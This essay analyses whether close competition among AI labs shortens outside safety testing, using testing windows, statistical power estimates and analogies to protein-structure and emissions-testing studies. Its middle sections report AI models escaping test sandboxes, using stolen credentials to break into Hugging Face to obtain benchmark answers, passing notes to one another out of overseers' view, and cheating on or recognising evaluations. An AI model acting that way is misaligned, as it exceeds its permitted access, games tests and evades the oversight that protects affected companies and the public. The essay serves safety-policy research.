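Under the three-point rule for parity, which leaves out Chinese labs, the race was close when METR began testing o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI led its American rivals by more than three points when testing began on GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5. Testers had an average of 14 days in the close races and 9.7 days in the others, the opposite of what we would expect if close competition led labs to cut safety work. If the index leaves out OpenAI's costly Pro models, GPT-5.5 becomes a fourth close case, and the averages are 12.5 days for the close cases and 10.5 for the others. If the index keeps the Pro models and includes Chinese labs, the fourth close case is instead GPT-4.5, because DeepSeek's R1 was 2.95 points behind o1, and the averages are 12.3 and 11 days.

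Even in the case of o1-preview, it is doubtful that OpenAI was under pressure. Anthropic led the public index by about one point while METR tested the model, but OpenAI already had the o1 models, so its managers had little reason to think they were behind.

### Why six releases are too few

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. If closeness has no effect on testing time, any three of the six windows could just as easily have been the contested ones. The test therefore compares the observed difference with the differences from all 20 ways of choosing three windows from six.

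With the windows as first listed, the contested mean is at least 0.3 days below the secure mean in 10 of the 20 groupings, so chance would produce a result this favourable half the time to the view that close rivals cut safety work. No grouping gives a smaller difference between the means, because the six windows total 71 days, an odd number, and two groups of three therefore can't have equal totals.

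The result would be most extreme if the three shortest windows, of 6, 7 and 8 days, were the contested ones. The contested windows would then average 7 days and the others 16.7, a reduction of well over half. Only one of the 20 possible groupings produces this result, so its probability under chance would be 5%, which just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. If the test also counted an equally extreme result in the other direction, the probability would be 10%, which does not meet the standard.

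This comparison could not detect a moderate effect. Suppose that three contested releases matched the three secure ones except that pressure from rivals cut each testing window by a third. Testers would have 7, 21 and 8 days for the secure releases and 4.7, 14 and 5.3 for the contested ones. Of the 20 ways to choose which three of the six releases are labeled contested, five would give a contested mean at least that low, a probability of 25%. Even if pressure cut every window in half, the probability would be 15%.

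The three-point rule gives the largest difference in the table of choices, but this result is no more convincing. Windows in close races would be at least 4.3 days longer in six of the 20 groupings, so a difference this large would arise by chance 30% of the time.

A study would need about 42 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-day cut in testing time, a third of the mean when the lead is secure. This assumes that testing windows vary as much within each group as they do here, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 days. OpenAI's six releases took 19 months, so at that rate it would take more than 20 years of disclosures to collect enough, and longer if one group filled up more slowly.

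The data make it hard to believe that OpenAI cut all of these windows sharply whenever its lead was contested. If it had halved every window, METR would have had 30 days with o3 and 28 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without the cut, well above the three weeks it spent on GPT-5, its longest known evaluation of an OpenAI model before release. OpenAI could still have made smaller cuts, or cut sharply at only some releases.

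The missing releases could also hide an effect. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI reportedly brought forward after Gemini 3 Pro appeared, has no disclosed testing window. If outsiders had no time to test it, the contested mean would fall from 11.7 days to 8.75. But GPT-5.4, released after OpenAI had held the record for 84 days, has no disclosed window either, and counting it as zero would lower the secure mean to 9 days, almost removing the difference. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's own tests, so it can't show whether the staff in the *Financial Times* report had too little time.

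### Adding Anthropic

Adding other labs would enlarge the sample but could also create a false result. Anthropic's disclosed testing windows are mostly shorter than OpenAI's. With one tester counted for each release, they are about seven days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at most seven for Sonnet 4.5, eight for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, an average of just over six.

Another lab held the record before each of these four releases, so all of them count as contested. Adding them to OpenAI's three contested releases lowers the mean testing time for contested releases from 11.7 to 8.6 days, while the mean for secure releases stays at 12. Testing time then appears to fall by 29% when the lead is contested, although OpenAI's own testing times barely differ between the two conditions. The apparent fall arises because the contested group includes many Anthropic releases and the secure group includes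 none.

Anthropic may have allowed less time for testing because it was behind, which would fit the view that laggards cut corners. But it never held the record around any of these releases, so they can't be compared with an Anthropic release made when its lead was secure. The two labs' figures also come from different testers, with the UK AI Security Institute providing most of Anthropic's and METR providing five of OpenAI's six.

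METR tested models from both companies in February 2025, which allows one fairer comparison. The two models came out three days apart. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week and had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days. It spent about the same time with each, even though Anthropic's best model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than eight points behind OpenAI's. This is weak evidence against rank affecting testing time, though METR's own schedule may have limited both tests to a week.

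The British institute's three testing windows at Anthropic give slightly more support to the idea that a lab becomes more careful as it catches up. The institute had the most time to test Opus 4.5, when Anthropic's best released model was 3.4 points behind the leader. The gap was more than five points before Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With only three releases, however, the longest window would coincide with the smallest gap a third of the time by chance.

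### Too few cases for the other proxies

System cards provide more dates, but their timing varies too little to show whether closeness affects it. Only four of the labs' cards were late or missing in 2025, and California's law has since removed most of the labs' choice over timing. The best comparison within OpenAI is between GPT-4.1 and o3, but both came out during the same close race, so it can't show an effect of closeness.

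Staged releases are even harder to compare. OpenAI chose to restrict GPT-6 Astra and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic was about two points behind both times, and there is no similar decision from a period when OpenAI was well ahead. A proper count would also need to include every model that a lab could have restricted but didn't. Marginal-risk clauses provide no cases, since no lab seems to have publicly invoked one.

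The depth of testers' access varies more, and it affects how much they can learn in a given time. METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on the o1 models' abilities in the time it had. Small changes to the models' agent software improved their results substantially, and many of their failures looked fixable. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its evaluation of GPT-5 was more informative because OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading and an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't hiding its abilities.

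One could score each release for depth of access, but METR's access to OpenAI's models has generally deepened over time. OpenAI shared some of its internal results for GPT-4.5 and o3, added the checklist for GPT-5, and later gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Comparing releases made under close and secure leads would therefore mostly measure which group contained the newer models.

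## Other explanations for changes in caution

Six releases are too few to show whether close rivals make OpenAI hurry. A larger sample might not show it either, because much else changed while the gap between the labs widened and narrowed. Almost every change in the record has a possible explanation other than closeness. Testers may have got fewer days because they were busy and because labs had automated some tests. System cards may have started coming out on time because California required it. OpenAI may have restricted GPT-5.6 because US officials intervened, and it may have paused its training in 2026 because its own agents had broken into other companies' systems.

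Each of these is a possible confounder, meaning something that affects both closeness and caution, or changes alongside them, and so can create or hide a link between the two. For example, something unrelated to rivalry that shortens tests can make close races look harmful if it acts mostly while the labs are level, or harmless if it acts mostly while one lab is ahead.

Under the three-point rule, the leading labs were at parity for 82% of 2024 (counting from the end of February), 57% of 2025 and 61% of 2026 up to early September. Because close races were somewhat more common in 2024, a steady decline in testing for any reason would make labs look more careful in close races than they were. OpenAI's three releases from close races came out about seven months earlier, on average, than its other three, so such a decline could explain why its testers had longer in close races (14 days against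 9.7). However, two of the shortest testing windows were also the two earliest, which counts against a steady decline.

### Busier labs and busier testers

A lab that releases models more often may spend less time testing each one without testing less overall. After GPT-4, OpenAI took 13 months to set another record on the Epoch index. Between December 2025 and April 2026 it set four, on average 44 days apart. If a lab spends 60 days a year on outside tests, it can give 20 days to each of three releases but only 7.5 to each of eight. Each small update may need less testing, but a study of individual releases would show a steep fall in caution.

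The sceptic also has to explain why releases became more frequent. If labs release small updates so that no rival stays ahead for long, frequent releases are one way that close competition shortens testing. A study that adjusted for release frequency would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

Automation, which OpenAI cited in April 2025, shortens testing, so counting days of testing exaggerates any loss of care. This would create a false link between competitive closeness and reduced caution only if labs automated more of their tests when they were closely matched. The number of experiments per release would measure effort better than days, but labs seldom publish it in a form outsiders can compare.

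More capable models have the opposite effect, because testing them well takes longer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise evaluations, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Harder tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, received a request for a tougher version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If labs allow more time for testing as their models improve, the increase could hide a cut in testing time caused by competition.

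A shortage of testers is the confounder most likely to make close races seem to reduce caution more than they do. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. When two labs launch at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in February 2025, the same few organisations have to divide their staff between them. Launches are more likely to coincide when labs respond to one another, so testing windows could shrink in close races even if neither lab wanted to hurry. Labs may also lack experienced staff with time to set up secure access for outsiders, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

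But labs are partly responsible for the shortage. Chan attributes the short windows, limited access and costly benchmarks to testing being voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. A lab could raise the usage limit or open access two weeks earlier without any new testers being trained. A lab that declines to do so because a rival is close is less cautious, however many testers there are.

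### Laws, officials and shareholders

California's disclosure law left large labs little choice over when to publish system cards. It probably doesn't bias the comparison much, because close races were about as common in the months after it took effect as in the year before. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 are more misleading, because officials imposed them while the labs were level. Counting them as voluntary would overstate the labs' caution in close races.

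A stock-market listing can make a lab more or less cautious. Before it sells shares, a lab has reason to release models quickly to show investors fast growth, but it also wants to avoid a scandal. Afterwards, it has more cash to cover a delay, but also shareholders who may object to one. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its listing, which was the largest on record, according to KTVU. The money may have made the delay easier to afford. Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the time, so if the listing did contribute, some of the caution seen in this close race was due to it. With only one such listing, nobody can estimate how much it mattered.

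### The break-in at Hugging Face

The biggest disturbance came in July 2026, about a month after Fable 5 had brought the labs back to parity. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately left safeguards off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to get online. A research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

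The models then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Nolan reported that they were trying to get the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

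Other labs soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by an outside firm. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

Labs became more cautious over the following months. OpenAI paused training twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. The leading labs remained close competitors throughout. This could mean that close competition does little harm, or that the scare was strong enough to outweigh its effect.

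Suppose a lab gives testers 20 days when it has a clear lead and no recent accident, and 23 days in a close race soon after a serious accident. Closeness may have had no effect while the accident added three days, or closeness may have cut the window by five days while the accident added eight. Comparing the two cases can't show which explanation is right. A release by a lab with a clear lead soon after an accident would help, but there has been none, because the labs seem to have been level since the breach.

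OpenAI's rules may also explain its pauses. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this in July. If the rules did prompt the pauses, then a threshold can restrain a lab when rivals are close, but the pauses reveal little about how the lab uses its discretion.

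Rivalry might also have caused the breach. If OpenAI's staff ignored the warnings because they were hurrying to keep up with Anthropic, competitive closeness first reduced caution and later, through the breach, increased it. A study that began in August would measure only the increase. The public accounts show that OpenAI missed the warnings, but they don't establish that competition was the reason.

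### Incidents and tests that labs don't report

Outsiders learn about most accidents and tests only when a lab reports them. According to KTVU, Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, and only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google had no incident on the public record all summer, so a researcher using labs without incidents as a comparison group would have wrongly included it.

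A lab can also limit what outside reviewers examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page analysis of the breach, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before that. The reviewers could explain the attack in detail, but they couldn't judge how carefully OpenAI had responded to the earlier signs.

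Published tests may also describe a different product from the one that causes harm. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models used inside labs often haven't had much safety testing, and that tests published before release may not reflect how staff have used the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that the Claude models involved in its three break-ins ran without the monitoring and filters it applies to public versions.

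Selective disclosure can bias a study in either direction. If labs hide short testing windows most often in close races, because rivals could use them to embarrass the lab, the published record will understate the harm of close competition. Extra press attention to new leaders would have the opposite effect. Researchers can't correct for this with statistics alone and need the same facts about every release, including those that a lab would prefer not to discuss.

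### When a short test creates a close race

So far the question has been whether something else causes changes in both closeness and caution. It is also possible that caution affects closeness.

Shorter testing can narrow the gap between labs, and a researcher who looks only at launch day may wrongly conclude that the narrow gap led the lab to hurry. For example, a leading lab's best model might score 160 while a follower's best public model scores 153. On 1 March the follower finishes a model that scores 159. It tests the model for two weeks instead of its usual six for a reason unrelated to the race, such as a contract that requires delivery in March. When it releases the model on 15 March, the gap falls from seven points to one.

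If the follower had tested for six weeks, it would have launched on 12 April. By then the leader might have released a model that scored 165, leaving a gap of six points. The researcher would then have recorded a long test and a clear lead. Two such releases would seem to confirm that close rivals cut safety work, even though rivalry influenced neither.

The bias depends on which lab hurries. A follower that shortens its tests narrows the gap, but a leader that does so widens it, because the leader's next model comes out before the follower has caught up. Caution has the reverse effects. While Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026, OpenAI appeared to have a clear lead on the index. Anthropic's restraint partly caused that lead, so it would be a mistake to treat the lead as the cause of the restraint.

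Measuring the gap when testing begins solves much of this problem. In the example, the follower was seven points behind on 1 March whichever schedule it chose. But a lab that always tests briefly will still stay closer to the front from one model to the next, so researchers would also have to compare each lab with its own usual practice.

### Hurried work on protein structures

Economists have dealt with similar problems in fields with far more data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of quality. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 newly solved structures using a combination of three of these measures, including how sharp the experimental data are and how well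 the proposed structure fits those data.

Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a structure of the same protein, or a nearly identical one, when the first team's result became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories met this definition. The definition leaves out rivals who gave up early and doesn't measure how much competition a team expected. They therefore also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite its structure. They based this estimate on facts available before the work began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

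Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, which had about a 6% chance. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same senior scientist, in case careless people choose important topics. The difference in quality fell to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, while the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

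Hill and Stein's best check was to compare ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which have less reason to compete. The genomics groups receive public funding to solve a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve in ways the data don't show, that should affect both kinds of group. Quality fell as potential rose in both, but more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations relative to low-potential ones and shortened the work by just over four months. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

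Hill and Stein would have missed the effect on quality if they had only compared structures in recorded races with the rest. Those in races were just 0.018 standard deviations worse, less than the margin of error, although teams finished them about five months sooner. Hill and Stein attribute the weak result to their noisy measure of competition. To get around the noise, they used the fact that human proteins attract more rivals. A human protein is 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and they estimate that this extra competition lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The method assumes that human proteins get worse structures only because more teams want them, which is hard to prove. Even so, studies of AI labs could have the same measurement problem. A gap on a public index is only a rough guide to the competition that managers expected, so a weak correlation could conceal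 a real effect.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each one, at random, that the chance of a rival team was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told that a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, a cut of about a third. But their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. People may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. If the answers are honest, a large cut in time can go with a much smaller cut in care, and the same could be true when AI labs shorten their testing windows.

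Competing teams may hurry even when second place still has value. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure got less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI labs could therefore hurry even though the second-best model still earns money.

### Lenient emissions tests

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied vehicle emissions testing, where customers want lax tests. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers are 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that failed them. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, and measured competition as the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

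Each additional neighbouring competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Only 7% of cars fail, so with each extra competitor, about one more in every 100 cars that should fail passes.

Dense areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition. As a comparison group, Bennett and colleagues used facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates there did not rise with the number of neighbours, and the published coefficients imply that they fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour. If dense and sparse areas differed only in competition, these rates would not have changed, so something else differs too.

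Two other checks are more convincing. The effect of competition appears almost entirely in cars built before 2001, which are tested under rules that make it easier for inspectors to cheat. The effect is absent for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages after a failure.

In their first year, new garages' pass rates rose by about 0.29 points for each neighbour, four times as much as at established garages. This gives some support to the view that competitors in a weak position take the most risks, since new garages have few loyal customers and 40% of them closed within a year. But a new garage without neighbours was stricter than an established one, and by the published coefficients it would have needed at least five neighbours to become more lenient.

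The two studies make it more plausible that competition reduces care at AI labs. The protein study is more relevant to how long labs test their models, because the scientists gave up quality to finish first. The garage study is a better parallel for restrictions on what users can do with a model, because customers benefit directly from leniency in both cases. Neither study shows how large the effect would be at a lab. Bennett and colleagues counted competitors but didn't measure how evenly matched they were. Later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost in hurried protein structures, whereas a lab can't take back a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

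### A study that could separate the causes

A study of AI labs could borrow several of these methods. Its unit would be one outside tester's work on one model release. The outcome would be the number of working days between the tester's first access to a near-final version and the launch, with zero for a tester that normally examines the lab's models but got no access. Researchers would measure closeness on the day access began, using the index scores available that day. The basic equation would be

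days = lab + tester + b × close + c × behind + d × (close × behind) + controls + error.

Here "close" is 1 if the nearest rival is within three index points and 0 otherwise, and "behind" is 1 if a rival has a better model. The "lab" and "tester" fixed effects give each lab and tester its own baseline, so a tester that always works fast wouldn't distort the result.

If having close rivals leads every lab to cut safety work, both b and b + d, the effect of closeness on a lab that is behind, would be negative. If falling behind matters more, c would be negative and b would be near zero. If competition rewards caution, b would be positive.

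The controls would include the model's improvement over its predecessor, the type of release (a new model, an update or a smaller version), and the number of other models the tester was examining that month. Researchers should report the results with and without the control for release type, because rivalry may lead labs to issue more small updates.

A separate baseline for each quarter would remove the effect of a major incident that affected every lab, such as the Hugging Face breach. But the gap between the top two labs is the same for both, so if the study covered only those two, the quarterly baselines would also remove most of the variation in closeness. The sample should therefore include labs further back, whose distance from their nearest rival changes at other times.

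Surprise launches by rivals would give stronger evidence. For example, a lab and its tester might agree on 20 days of testing, and on the eighth day a rival might release a better model that nobody outside the company expected. If the lab then launches after 15 days, it has cut testing by five days. Researchers could compare such cuts with schedule changes when no rival launched. The lab chose its plan before the surprise, so a short plan can't have caused the cut. Launches that the press had predicted wouldn't count, because the lab might have allowed for them in its plan.

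The study also needs a placebo test, which looks for an effect that can't exist. Researchers could rerun the analysis with rival launches from 60 to 90 days after the release. Those launches can't have shortened tests that were already over, and the lab is unlikely to have known about them in advance. If the analysis still found an apparent effect, something else must be producing it, such as a busy season when every lab hurries and launches.

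The number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly

N = 7.84 × σ² / (p(1 − p) × δ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of testing time, p is the share of releases made in close races and δ is the effect in days. (The 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance.) With the σ of 6.5 days from OpenAI's six windows, and with labs close about two-thirds of the time, a study would need about 94 releases to detect a four-day cut. If the fixed effects and controls explained half the variance, it would need 47. Four labs that each disclosed the windows for four releases a year would supply those in about three years. Several testers working on the same release would add less information than the same number of separate releases, because one launch date limits them all.

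The study of surprise launches could use fewer releases, because departures from a plan probably vary less than the plans themselves. If the departures had a standard deviation of three days, and a surprise launch interrupted one set of tests in seven, about 36 releases would be enough. Only about five of them would be interrupted, though, so one unusual case could change the result. One in seven is a reasonable guess for two-week windows, because the lead has changed about once every 100 days since early 2024. It is somewhat optimistic, because some of those changes came from the lab's own launches.

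This version depends on knowing how long labs originally planned for the tests to last, which they don't now publish. Testers could record the agreed dates with a third party before testing begins and release them after the launch, when they would be of little use to a competitor.
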